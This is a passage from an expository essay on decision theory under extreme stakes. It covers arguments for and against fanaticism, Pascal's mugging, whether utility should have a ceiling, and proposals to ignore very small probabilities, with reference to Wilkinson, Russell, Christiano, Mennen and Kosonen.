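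Francis imagines that the distant lives depend on whether a stranger in that galaxy attempts a rescue. The stranger's decision would then change which project on Earth is better, although neither project affects the stranger or the people in danger there.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson makes a similar argument about the past, adapting an old objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average happiness. On that view, creating a new person improves the world only if that person is happier than the average of everyone who ever lives. Prospective parents might therefore need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were to judge whether having a child would improve the world.

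Someone who rejects fanaticism must hold that, for some sure good v and some small probability ε, no prize at probability ε is better than v. Suppose they must choose between v and a prize at probability ε, and that total value includes whatever happened in ancient Egypt, which their choice doesn't affect. If a different Egyptian history could change how the two options rank, they need to study Egyptology before choosing. They can avoid this by adopting a principle Wilkinson calls Background Independence, which says that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of both options never changes their ranking.

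Even then, uncertainty about Egypt can reverse the verdict. Wilkinson shows this with a modest principle called stochastic dominance, under which one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

For any total value the world might reach, the safe option makes the difference between reaching it and falling short only if Egypt left the world short by v or less. The risky option, if its prize is large enough, makes the difference in a fraction ε of all the cases in which Egypt left the world short, however large the shortfall. If the uncertainty about Egypt is spread widely enough, shortfalls of v or less make up less than a fraction ε of all shortfalls, whatever the total. The risky option is then more likely to reach any given total, so it is better by stochastic dominance.

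The uncertainty must have a particular shape. If v is one life and ε is one in a million, one suitable shape is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, wide enough that no more than half the probability lies within a million lives of its centre. Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a distribution, which makes this a milder problem than if the ranking depended on what actually happened there. But he still thinks it absurd for the ranking to depend on anyone's beliefs about Egypt.

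Wilkinson considers a further objection, the Indology Objection, more serious. It replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilisation of 3300 to 1300 BCE, about which historians know less. Suppose that many years of research would reveal exactly how well life went there. Given Background Independence, a person who rejects fanaticism knows that they will judge the risky option no better than the safe one, whatever the research shows. But until they do the research, they must judge the risky option better, by stochastic dominance. Wilkinson asks why anyone should need years of research to reach a judgement that they can already predict with certainty.

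### Gambles that are better than all their prizes

Fanaticism also has strange consequences. For any prize, a fanatic can find a second prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for sure. They can then find a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for sure, and continue this way forever. Beckstead and Thomas combine these prizes into one gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and so on.

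This gamble is better than every prize it can give. For example, a player who wins the third prize would rather have had a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and the gamble offers at least that. So whatever the player wins, they would give it up for another turn. The St Petersburg game has the same feature for anyone who maximises expected utility, but here it follows from fanaticism and some weak assumptions, without the expected-utility rule. This feature violates the principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both this gamble, the principle implies that the gamble is better than itself.

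Anyone who accepts fanaticism about finite prizes must also agree with Pascal that any chance of an infinite reward is worth more than any finite good. Fanatics would give up any finite good for a tiny chance, such as one in 10^30, of some larger finite good. An infinite good is better still, so they must also prefer the same chance of that.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine people in the distant future who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a finite utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and will continue unless they become completely certain that it is hopeless.

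Wilkinson replies to the general sense that fanaticism is absurd by citing evidence that people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

This is a good reason not to reject fanaticism on instinct alone. But people also have poor intuitions about enormous numbers, so the same doubt applies to the feeling that 10^50,000 years is clearly worth a little more risk than 10^49,999. The argument also doesn't help with the gamble that is better than every one of its prizes, because that problem comes from the logic of the thesis.

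### Russell's criticism

Russell rejects both the distant-galaxy argument and the Indology Objection as they stand, because the general principles that make them attractive conflict with fanaticism or with stochastic dominance. Like Wilkinson, he assumes stochastic dominance.

The distant-galaxy argument relies on a principle called Separability, which says that if one option is better than another, it remains better when the same far-off prospect is added to both. Russell adapts a result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that this principle cannot be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. The example uses one coin tossed until it lands heads and a second coin tossed once. Lottery W gives 2 lives if the first coin takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lottery X gives one life if the second coin lands heads, and otherwise one less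 than twice the number W gives. Lottery Y is the same as X, but with heads and tails swapped for the second coin.

| Number of happy lives | Extra coin heads, 1 toss | Extra coin heads, 2 tosses | Extra coin tails, 1 toss | Extra coin tails, 2 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

X has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7, while W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8. W is therefore better than X by stochastic dominance, and better than Y for the same reason. Separability then implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. But the two pairs produce the same number of lives however the coins land.

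The contradiction depends on lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. In the 2021 working-paper version, *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell shows that a version of Separability restricted to finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance. The distant-galaxy argument needs only this restricted version, since the table of projects has only three possibilities. However, Russell sees no obvious reason to accept the restricted version without the general principle. The natural reason for ignoring a distant galaxy is that nothing anyone here does will change it, and this is also true in the infinite cases, where the principle fails.

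One can keep full Separability by denying that enough extra lives far away can always make up for losses nearby. For example, the value of each galaxy might have a ceiling, and the value of the world might be the sum of those values. The total would then have a ceiling too, so Fanaticism would be false.

The Indology Objection has a more direct problem, because it relies on a principle that Russell proves rules out fanaticism, given stochastic dominance. Under this principle, which Russell calls Negative Reflection, one option is not better than another now if it will not be better whatever a person learns.

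A fanatic can face two independent gambles, each better than any of its possible prizes, where each prize in the second is a step higher than the corresponding prize in the first. The second gamble is better by stochastic dominance. But if the fanatic learns what the second gamble pays, they will prefer the first, still unplayed, because it is better than any single finite prize. So a fanatic also knows in advance that more information would change their mind, which is the same inconsistency that Wilkinson finds in other people's views.

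A weaker principle, Russell's version of the Sure Thing Principle, survives. Under it, if two options are equally good supposing that some event does not happen, then their overall ranking is the same as their ranking supposing that it does. Together with Background Independence, stochastic dominance and some assumptions about comparing and compensating for outcomes, this principle implies that at least one of positive and negative fanaticism is true.

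In Russell's model, a person can avoid letting tiny chances of enormous good decide, yet still let tiny chances of enormous harm do so. Let the utility of a world with n happy lives be -2^-n, which rises from -1 towards 0 without reaching it. This rule satisfies Background Independence, and no number of happy lives can make a tiny chance of them irresistible. But if negative numbers represent unhappy lives, the utility of 1 unhappy life is -2, that of 10 is -1,024, and utility has no lower bound. A one in 10^30 chance of 100 unhappy lives is then worse than one unhappy life for sure. Someone with these utilities could ignore the promises of Bostrom's mugger, but not a threat to create enough unhappy lives.

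Russell concludes that every consistent view is very strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. He has not refuted fanaticism, because the restricted principles survive, but its defenders can no longer claim support from sweeping principles such as Separability and Negative Reflection. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the premises of an Egyptology argument can be defended against these objections and that the argument remains compelling. Bottomley and Williamson continue the dispute in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (*Ethics*, January 2025).

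### Being unsure whether fanaticism is true

Someone who cannot decide between these views may still have to act like a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who gives some credence to several theories of value, each of which ranks gambles by expected utility. The person's own preferences also follow expected utility. They never go against a comparison on which all the theories agree, and if some theories favour an option and the rest are indifferent, the person favours it too. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the person's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero:

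u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If even one of the theories has no upper limit on utility, the weighted sum has none either, provided that the other theories also count larger prizes as better. A fanatical theory with a weight of one in a billion can still determine the choice, though the prize may have to be about a billion times larger.

Beckstead and Thomas do not regard this as a proof that everyone should be a fanatic. It can equally be read as an objection to using expected utility for uncertainty about values. Gustafsson and Torpman defend an alternative called My Favourite Theory, which tells people to follow the theory they think most likely. A person whose favourite theory is timid can refuse the devil's later tickets, even if they take the case for fanaticism seriously.

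## Whether value has a ceiling

Someone who finds fanaticism unacceptable can hold that value has a ceiling, so that any number of lives is at most a fixed amount better than one life. This is a form of timidity and has the drawbacks that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Paul Christiano argues that having no ceiling is worse, because preferences with no upper limit are inconsistent. He gives the proof in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the post Soares was commenting on.

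### A lottery that is worse than itself

A lottery here is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and A < B means that B is better than A. Christiano proves that no preferences between lotteries satisfy all three of these conditions:

- **Antisymmetry.** It is never true that both A < B and B < A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is a starting outcome X0 and an endless sequence X1, X2, X4, X8, …, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that X0 is worse than an even chance of X0 or X1, X1 is worse than an even chance of X0 or X2, X2 is worse than an even chance of X0 or X4, and so on.
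- **Dominance.** If A0 < B0, A1 < B1, A2 < B2 and so on, then a lottery over the A's is worse than a lottery that gives the corresponding B's with the same probabilities.

Someone who counts every life equally meets the second condition. X0 could be saving nobody, and the later outcomes could be saving 1, 3, 9 and 27 people, tripling each time. Now consider this lottery:

X∞ = ½X0 + ¼X1 + ⅛X2 + 1/16 X4 + …

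It has a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving one person, a 1/8 chance of saving three, and so on. Replace each prize with an even chance of X0 or the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one:

X∞ < ½(½X0 + ½X1) + ¼(½X0 + ½X2) + ⅛(½X0 + ½X4) + …

But multiplying out the right-hand side gives X0 a probability of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + …, which adds up to ½. X1 gets ¼, X2 gets ⅛, and X4 gets 1/16. These are the probabilities we started with, so the improved lottery is X∞ again. Therefore X∞ < X∞, which violates antisymmetry.

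The proof doesn't assume that the person has a utility function, that their preferences are transitive, or that they can compare every pair of options. It also doesn't need prizes that more than double in value. Christiano notes that increases of 0.00001% would give the same result with a different mixture.

If harms are unbounded too, an even weaker form of dominance leads to a contradiction. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of saving 1 person, a 1/4 chance of killing 3, a 1/8 chance of saving 9, a 1/16 chance of killing 27, and so on. If the outcomes are grouped in consecutive pairs, each pair is bad on balance, with the first pair contributing ½ − ¾, or −¼. If the first outcome is instead set aside and the rest are paired, each pair is good on balance, with the first pair contributing −¾ + 9/8, or +⅜. If a mixture of bad lotteries must be bad and a mixture of good ones good, the lottery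 is therefore both worse and better than doing nothing.

In a follow-up post, Christiano weakened the dominance condition for the one-sided case to require only that replacing each part of a lottery with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Someone who is indifferent between all lotteries with infinite expected value could satisfy this, so the new proof adds transitivity and a condition that rules out such indifference. That condition requires that if B is better than A, a lottery between them is better than A and worse than B. If harms as well as goods are unbounded, the proof needs only transitivity and a weak dominance condition that compares a lottery to a single outcome.

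### Giving up the infinite lotteries instead

Several people replied that the trouble comes from X∞ having infinitely many possible prizes, not from unbounded utility. Soares objected that Christiano assumes people must have preferences over every lottery that can be built by combining infinitely many others. Christiano acknowledged this assumption and thought it reasonable to reject.

Standard decision theory leaves room for such a reply. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantee ranking by expected utility only for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and they allow utility to be unbounded. Leonard Savage's axioms also cover infinite lotteries, and they force utility to be bounded. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, showed that theories like Savage's can allow unbounded utility and still handle many infinite lotteries,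 including any distribution with a finite mean. X∞ is not among them if each life counts equally, because its expected number of lives is infinite.

Christiano objects to restricting the lotteries mainly because our real uncertainty about the number of happy people already seems to him to have an infinite expectation. He also doubts that considering finitely many outcomes at a time avoids the problem. If a person might face infinitely many different decisions over a lifetime, each with only a few possible outcomes, then the parents deciding how to raise that person already face an infinite mixture.

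Others would keep the lotteries and restrict dominance. One commenter said it was unsurprising that the St Petersburg game breaks dominance, since it breaks many otherwise sensible principles, and suggested exempting gambles that are better than all their possible results. But the usual reasons for accepting dominance don't depend on the number of outcomes being finite. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs show this with an argument that one writer retold using a genie. A person holds a gamble of infinite expected value, and the genie offers to reveal what it will pay. Any amount the genie reveals will be finite, so the person will then pay $100 to swap it for a fresh gamble of the same kind. This leaves them with the same kind of gamble they started with and $100 less. If they foresee this, they will pay the genie $50 not to tell them. Philosophers use the same kind of guaranteed loss to argue for dominance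 in finite cases.

Christiano says that practical questions, more than impossibility proofs, turned him against unbounded utility. He gives rough probabilities for several ways in which the future could be far larger than expected:

- There may be a 5% chance that a civilisation could run almost without using up its energy, and so last long enough to contain 10^100 times as many happy lives.
- There may be a 1% chance that such a civilisation would also get exponential returns on the resources it gathers early, which would make rapid expansion into space enormously valuable.
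- There may be a 20% chance that the universe is vaster still and full of civilisations like ours, in which case surviving matters more than expanding quickly.

Each possibility outweighs the smaller ones, and possibilities can be combined into larger ones, so whether speed or survival matters more depends on which possibilities one compares. Soares was less troubled by this. He would set aside regions that nobody here can reach, and he suspects that accumulating errors would limit how long a nearly reversible civilisation could keep computing.

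### How low the ceiling has to be

Any ceiling on utility is enough to answer Christiano's proof, but a very high one does not resolve the case of the man in the alley. If utility levelled off around the value of 3^^^^3 lives, every expected utility would be finite, but a threat to 3^^^3 people would be as powerful as before. This is why Soares calls the dispute over unbounded utility a "proxy war". It seems to him that people who say utility must be bounded usually mean that it can be at most cosmically large.

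A simple formula shows how much depends on the height of the ceiling. Let the utility of saving n lives be

u(n) = n/(n + K)

Utility always rises as the number of lives, n, grows, but it never reaches 1. When n is much smaller than K, each life adds about 1/K, so lives count almost equally. At n = K, utility is half its upper limit.

Suppose an agent must choose between saving one life for sure and taking a 10^-20 chance of saving more. If value has a ceiling, the second option can never be worth more than 10^-20 of that ceiling, however many lives are at stake.

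| | K = 10^12 | K = 10^50 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of one life for sure | about 10^-12 | about 10^-50 |
| Upper limit on the utility of a 10^-20 chance of any prize | 10^-20 | 10^-20 |
| Better option if the prize is large enough | The sure life | The prize |

With K at 10^12, the sure life is better than any prize at those odds. With K at 10^50, the prize is better if it offers a little over 10^20 lives, which is almost exactly the number needed without a ceiling. In general, a sure life is better than any prize whose probability is below about 1/K. If we measure Bostrom's offer in happy days rather than lives, his Pascal would keep his wallet with K at 10^12 and hand it over with K at 10^50, because he thinks the probability that the mugger is honest is one in 10^16.

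The lower ceiling also has a drawback. Suppose the agent with K at 10^12 is already certain of saving 10^20 lives. The utility of that outcome is about 1 − 10^-8, so no improvement can add more than 10^-8. An extra 10^-7 risk of losing everything lowers expected utility by about 10^-7, ten times as much. The agent therefore refuses that risk for any gain, even saving 3^^^3 lives. By contrast, the agent with K at 10^50 would give up those 10^20 lives for a 10^-29 chance of saving a large enough number of others.

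The choice also depends on whose lives n counts. If n includes everyone who ever lives, and M people exist whatever the agent does, then one extra life for sure is better than any prize with a probability below about 1/(M + K). If M is 10^30, even the agent with K at 10^12 will give up a sure life for a 10^-20 chance of enough others. A low ceiling therefore gives less protection when M is large, and the agent needs to know about distant people before choosing, as in Wilkinson's Egyptology argument. The formula 1 − e^(−n/K) avoids this, since adding M lives to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged. But like the similar formula in Russell's model, it gives no protection against threats to create unhappy lives.

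Diminishing value without a ceiling is not enough to make someone refuse the first trade in *The Lifespan Dilemma*. Omega's salesman points out that someone whose utility is only the logarithm of their lifespan still gains enormously from it. The logarithm of the original lifespan, 10^(10^10) years, is 10 billion, and the trade raises that logarithm to 10^(10^10). A person whose utility had a low enough ceiling would turn the trade down, but might also refuse to pay a penny for the longer life even if it carried no extra risk.

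### Mennen's case against linear utility

A ceiling seems arbitrary to anyone who thinks that two happy planets are exactly twice as good as one, and a million planets a million times as good. Alex Mennen, a writer on decision theory, calls this view the linear utility hypothesis. He argued against it in a 2017 post and a sequel, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* (2018).

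In Mennen's main example, humanity can either become a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but Mennen thinks almost everyone would consider it crazy. The usual ways of dismissing a mugger don't apply, because neither probability is tiny. One critic suggested that people are comparing the exponents, 100 and 102, and so fail to notice that one population is a hundred times larger. Another proposed that extinction is bad in itself, apart from the lives lost. Mennen answered that large enough populations would outweigh any fixed penalty for extinction.

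A smaller example is a person who can either live a normal life for n more years, or live the next year and then repeat it n times, with their memory of it erased each time. If the value of a life is just the sum of the values of its years, repeating a better-than-average year is an improvement. Mennen expects almost everyone to prefer the normal life, because people care about how their experiences fit together.

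Mennen also treats refusing to pay the mugger as direct evidence of a ceiling. Unbounded utility implies fanaticism, so someone who would refuse no matter how much the mugger promised has bounded utility, unless their credence in the promise falls as the promise grows. Mennen doubts that anyone's credence falls as low as 1 in 3^^^3.

A better argument for linearity applies on a small scale. If utility changes smoothly and one person can affect only a tiny part of everything that matters, saving 20,000 birds should be worth about ten times as much as saving 2,000. Mennen is sympathetic to this argument but points out that it doesn't apply to choices that affect a large share of what exists, which is the kind of choice the mugger claims to offer.

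The 2018 post makes a more basic objection, that linear utility gives no answer to the mugging. Suppose there are 3^^^3 copies of you, and a real "Matrix Lord" will kill nearly all of them unless one copy pays. This favours paying. An equally large world in which many copies meet impostors favours refusing, because the wasted payments add up. A world with (3^^^3)^2 copies, 3^^^3 of whom meet real Matrix Lords, favours paying again, and so on without end. Mennen compares the calculation to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to total 0 or 1 depending on how one groups the terms. When some readers of the first post concluded that they ought to pay, Mennen replied that linear utility can't support that conclusion either, because the expected utilities don't converge.

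### Whether larger universes matter more

Christiano prefers a different kind of limit. He tentatively holds that importance hardly depends on size among reasonably large universes, and he does not think a universe twice as large is generally twice as important. Within any one universe, though, he thinks twice as much flourishing is close to twice as good. He might care twice as much about a universe of 10^30 people as about an equally simple one of 10^20, or only 1.000001 times as much, but he finds it implausible that he should care 10^10 times as much. On this view, each life counts for less in a larger universe.

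This avoids some of the timidity that comes from putting every life on a single curve. Christiano's view probably implies that humanity should accept an added extinction risk of 10^-7 to double its population from 10^20 to 2 × 10^20, since both outcomes belong to the same universe, whereas the agent with K at 10^12 would refuse.

To make the view more appealing, Christiano offers an argument from copied universes, although it is not his own reason for holding it. Suppose one universe has 10^20 people and another consists of 10^10 copies of it, for a total of 10^30 people. Describing the second takes only a few more words, so a simplicity prior makes it only slightly less probable. There are also simple universes that contain 3^^^3 copies of the first one, and these account for nearly all the people in the calculation. Making 10^10 times as many copies lengthens the description only slightly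 and makes up the difference between 10^20 and 10^30 people, so starting with the larger number gives a universe no great advantage.

Christiano acknowledges that nobody with unbounded utility can reason this way, since the sums are infinite. His argument is better seen as explaining why raw population is a poor guide to importance than as proving that his alternative is correct.

Mennen discusses one way to make the alternative precise, in which everything that exists gets a share of a fixed total weight of 1. Utility can then be linear in weight and still have a ceiling. An agent who thinks their own share is 10^-100 can't believe that the mugger controls 3^^^3 times as much, since that would exceed the total. If the mugger is telling the truth, the agent's share must be about 1/3^^^3, far smaller than they thought. If they give that possibility a probability below 10^-100, they can keep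 their money.

Mennen sees no strong reason to think that such weights are part of reality. If they are only a matter of preference, it seems strange to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience in another. An agent with a share of 10^-100 is also still vulnerable to any story they find more probable than that, so the limit has to be low enough here too.

It might seem more natural to say that duplicates add less value. Mennen gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are both in danger, when only one can be saved. If a copy of Alice has just been made and is on its way to a distant planet, Mennen would count this in favour of saving Bob, because a copy of Alice would survive either way. Soares has conflicting intuitions about whether running the same happy simulation a second time adds almost nothing or doubles the value.

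A more general version, the saturation view, holds that each kind of wellbeing adds less value the more often people have already experienced it. A critic on the newsletter site of Forethought, a research organisation, objects that if one kind of perfect bliss were already common enough, it would be better to give one person the first M&M ever eaten than to give infinitely many people lives of that bliss. Christiano is not drawn to counting distinct experiences either, and thinks every concrete version he knows of has crazy consequences.

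### "Not up for grabs"

All these proposals require people to value large numbers less than they may think they do. Yudkowsky had objected to that kind of requirement in 2008, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that anyone with unbounded utility can be led into a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He argued that decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want, so someone who loves life without limit should replace a theory that fails for them rather than value life less.

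Yudkowsky compares two gambles to show that his utility is unbounded. The first gives an 80.0001% chance of living N years. The second gives an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. He prefers the second for every finite N. Suppose his utility had a ceiling, and living forever were worth exactly the limit that longer and longer finite lives approach. For a large enough N, the difference in value between living N years and living forever would then be negligible. He would prefer the first gamble, because in the remaining 0.0001% of cases N years is much better than a googolplex. So his utility must have no ceiling, given that assumption about living forever. Someone who thinks never dying has a special value of its own could share his preference and still have bounded utility.

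Christiano accepts part of this. He writes that having unbounded utilities is "just a statement about our preferences", and it isn't clear that anyone can simply reject it. But people can be wrong about their preferences. If someone feels that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, at least one of those intuitions doesn't describe what they want, even if B could never happen. Christiano thinks the feeling that bigger is always proportionally better may be mistaken in the same way. Yudkowsky's experience gives this some support. At the end of *The Lifespan Dilemma*, he admits that the case confuses him and that his intuitive responses get stranger the more he demands answers.

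Soares finds it counterintuitive to care less about a person because the universe around them is large. He also doubts that whole universes are the right things to assign utilities to. Probabilities and utilities work well for choices between everyday outcomes, such as "I come back from the store with milk" and coming back without it. It may be a mistake to extend the same method to entire universes, and if so, no ceiling on value is needed to explain why it breaks down there. Soares has no worked-out replacement. Christiano thinks there may not be one for people who insist that every universe is far less important than some larger one, and he gives about even odds that their problem has no satisfying solution.

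## Ignoring small probabilities, and other rules for risk

Someone who thinks that every life counts equally, however many there are, can still refuse the mugger by treating very small probabilities as zero. They pick a threshold, ignore every outcome less probable than that, and maximise expected value over the rest. The idea is old. The philosopher Petra Kosonen recounts in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023) that Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason.

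The philosophers Nicholas J. J. Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the rule. Smith (2014) argues that every norm for a practical activity needs a tolerance. If a plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, a board 2 mm wider or narrower will do just as well. Smith thinks people can neglect small enough probabilities in the same way. Monton (2019) argues that because people live only once, they have good reason to avoid a choice that will probably make their life go badly, even if it has the highest expected utility. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* objects that the board's tolerance has a reason, such as hardware that fits any width in the range. Smith's argument needs a comparable reason for neglecting small probabilities.

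Monton regards the threshold as partly subjective and infers his own from the $50 he would pay to play the St Petersburg game. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected prize, so he must be counting the first 50 and ignoring the rest, which puts his threshold at about one in 10^15. Bostrom's Pascal thought there was a one in 10^16 chance that the mugger would keep his promise. With Monton's threshold, Pascal would keep his wallet no matter how many happy days the mugger offered.

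Below the threshold, the size of the stakes makes no difference. Someone with Monton's threshold would decline a one in 10^30 chance of saving lives, whether it was 10^50 lives or 3^^^3. Above the threshold, the stakes count in full. If the same person gave the mugger's story a probability of one in a trillion, a threat to 10^50 people would outweigh almost everything else they cared about. The rule is therefore timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in probability from above the threshold to below it.

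### One risk or many small ones

The main problem with ignoring small probabilities is that the result depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose the chance of a crash on a two-mile drive to the shops is one in 100,000. A driver who ignores chances below one in a billion should still take this risk seriously and wear a seat belt. But the drive is 126,720 inches long, and the chance of a crash in any one inch is only about one in 13 billion. If the driver lists a crash in each inch as a separate outcome, every crash falls below the threshold and the seat belt seems pointless. The danger is the same either way, and the rule provides no basis for choosing one description over the other.

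Kosonen calls this simple version naive discounting. She also describes versions that first rank outcomes from worst to best. In stochastic discounting, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome and works upwards, adding each improvement multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. They stop when that chance falls below the threshold. Suppose a project will save at least 10 people, with a 10% chance of saving 100 and a one in 10^12 chance of saving 10^50. The first 10 lives are certain, and the next 90 add 9 in expectation. With a threshold of one in a billion, the calculation stops there, so the project is worth 19 lives rather than about 10^38.

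Tail discounting removes the best and worst outcomes, up to a small total probability at each end. Both versions can handle the seat belt case, because the chance of a result at least as bad as a crash is about one in 100,000 no matter how finely the driver divides the road.

Thresholds also cause trouble when every option is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose someone can choose between two free missile launchers to use against an approaching asteroid, one with a one in a billion chance of success and the other with a one in 2 billion chance. The first is plainly better, but a person who treats both chances as zero has no reason to prefer it. They could use the real probabilities to break the tie. But Rethink Priorities asks why those probabilities should matter for choosing between the launchers and not for deciding whether to launch at all.

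### Many people ignoring the same danger

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raises a related problem about groups. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people can each launch a missile at moderate cost. Each missile has an independent one in a billion chance of deflecting the asteroid. A person who ignores chances below one in 100 million considers only the cost and does nothing. If everyone reasons this way, everyone dies, even though launching all the missiles would give about a 63% chance of deflecting the asteroid.

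Kosonen suggests that people in this position should evaluate their choices together. If the group's total chance of success is above the threshold, no member should ignore their own share of it. This does not require anyone to pay the mugger. Even if a googolplex of people all paid Bostrom's mugger, the chance that he would reward any of them would still be tiny, because every reward depends on the same fact, whether he has magical powers.

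A reader commenting on a summary of Kosonen's paper objects that nobody chooses for the whole group. Someone who judges actions by their consequences should compare the results of their own options, and "everyone launches" is not one of them. The reader sees two ways to justify counting the group's total. One is to follow whatever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it, and the other is to treat one's own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Both are substantial commitments, so the threshold rule gives the obvious answer about the asteroid only when combined with another disputed theory.

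### Discounting and the far future

Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not remove most of the reason to care about human extinction, even though the largest estimates of the loss from extinction depend on improbable futures. Naive discounting doesn't settle whether to ignore extinction risks, because a person can describe a risk narrowly, as extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055, or broadly, as extinction this century, and the probability of the broad version is above any reasonable threshold. Tail discounting doesn't exclude extinction, because extinction is not an extreme outcome. There is a real chance that the future will be good, and also a real chance that it will contain more suffering than happiness, which would be worse than extinction.

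The argument also doesn't depend on humanity settling other planets. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives, and compares this with spending the same amount on reducing extinction risks.

| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the chance of extinction this century | Future people needed to match 2.5 lives |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |
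| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 82,500 trillion |

If the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years on average, 12 trillion people would live over another 87,000 years, enough to favour AI safety over malaria prevention. About 140 trillion would live over a million years, enough to favour pandemic prevention over malaria prevention too. If humanity lasts a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, all three do better than malaria prevention.

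Someone could still object that a one in 10 billion chance of making a difference is small enough to ignore. Kosonen again replies that donors should consider what they can achieve together. A deliberately cautious estimate is that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the chance of extinction by at least one in 100,000. The difficulty about counting the group's total also applies to this reply.

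With tail discounting, however, the objection may not arise. The method removes outcomes that are improbable and extreme, but it doesn't remove small changes in the probability of the outcomes that remain. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of a future with 10^50 lives. Both outcomes are far too probable to discount, so reducing the chance of extinction by 10^-20 is worth 10^30 lives, as it would be without discounting. The method therefore wouldn't help someone who adopted it to keep tiny probabilities from determining their choices in a case like this.

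They might decide to ignore small changes in probability as well, but this can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a draw with 1,000 equally likely tickets will determine how many people are rescued, and every ticket rescues 2,000. Someone offers to add one person to every ticket and take 1,001 people off ticket 1. A person who ignores changes in probability of one in 1,000 or less will accept, because they treat the extra life as certain and ignore the improbable loss. They will then accept the same offer for ticket 2, and for every other ticket. After 1,000 trades, every ticket has gained 1,000 people and lost 1,001, so 1,999 people will be rescued whichever ticket is drawn. With a lower threshold, the same loss would take more trades.

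### When the evidence is too coarse

Rethink Priorities defends a more limited kind of rounding down, based on the quality of the evidence for a probability. Someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times knows the chance of all heads is 1 in 2^100. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion isn't based on a model like the coin's, and only reflects uncertainty about what kind of world this is.

Evidence limits how finely people can distinguish probabilities. Weather forecasters may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, people may treat the values within it as equivalent when they decide what to do. For a far-fetched story, the range often includes zero, so they may treat the story as having no chance of being true.

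Monton illustrates the problem with a second mugger. The first asks for your wallet and promises a billion dollars, which you think he has a one in a billion chance of paying. But if you refuse, another mugger might offer you two billion. You should refuse if the chance of this is greater than one in two billion and hand over the wallet if it is less, and nobody has evidence to settle which it is.

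This approach makes the threshold less arbitrary, because the threshold depends on what the evidence can distinguish. People must still choose, for example, how confident they need to be that a probability is above a given figure before acting on it. The principles of rational choice stay the same below the threshold, but people can no longer apply them. The seat belt is no longer a problem, because accident statistics support the figure for the whole drive and there is no reason to round it down.

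The asteroid case is harder. Suppose the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is between zero and one in 900 million. Rounding down to zero seems reckless, and Rethink Priorities concedes that cases like this cast the most doubt on the view. It answers that people may choose a figure within the range on practical grounds, and that they should use a higher one here because wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than losing the Earth. Rounding down is more reasonable when every option carries a comparable danger. For example, there might be a one in 5 billion chance that terrorists will steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

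But the same practical reasoning seems to favour paying the mugger, since losing five dollars is a much smaller mistake than letting 3^^^3 people die. The view avoids this conclusion only if refusing might also save a vast number of people, as in Monton's example of the second mugger; the coarseness of the evidence is not enough by itself.

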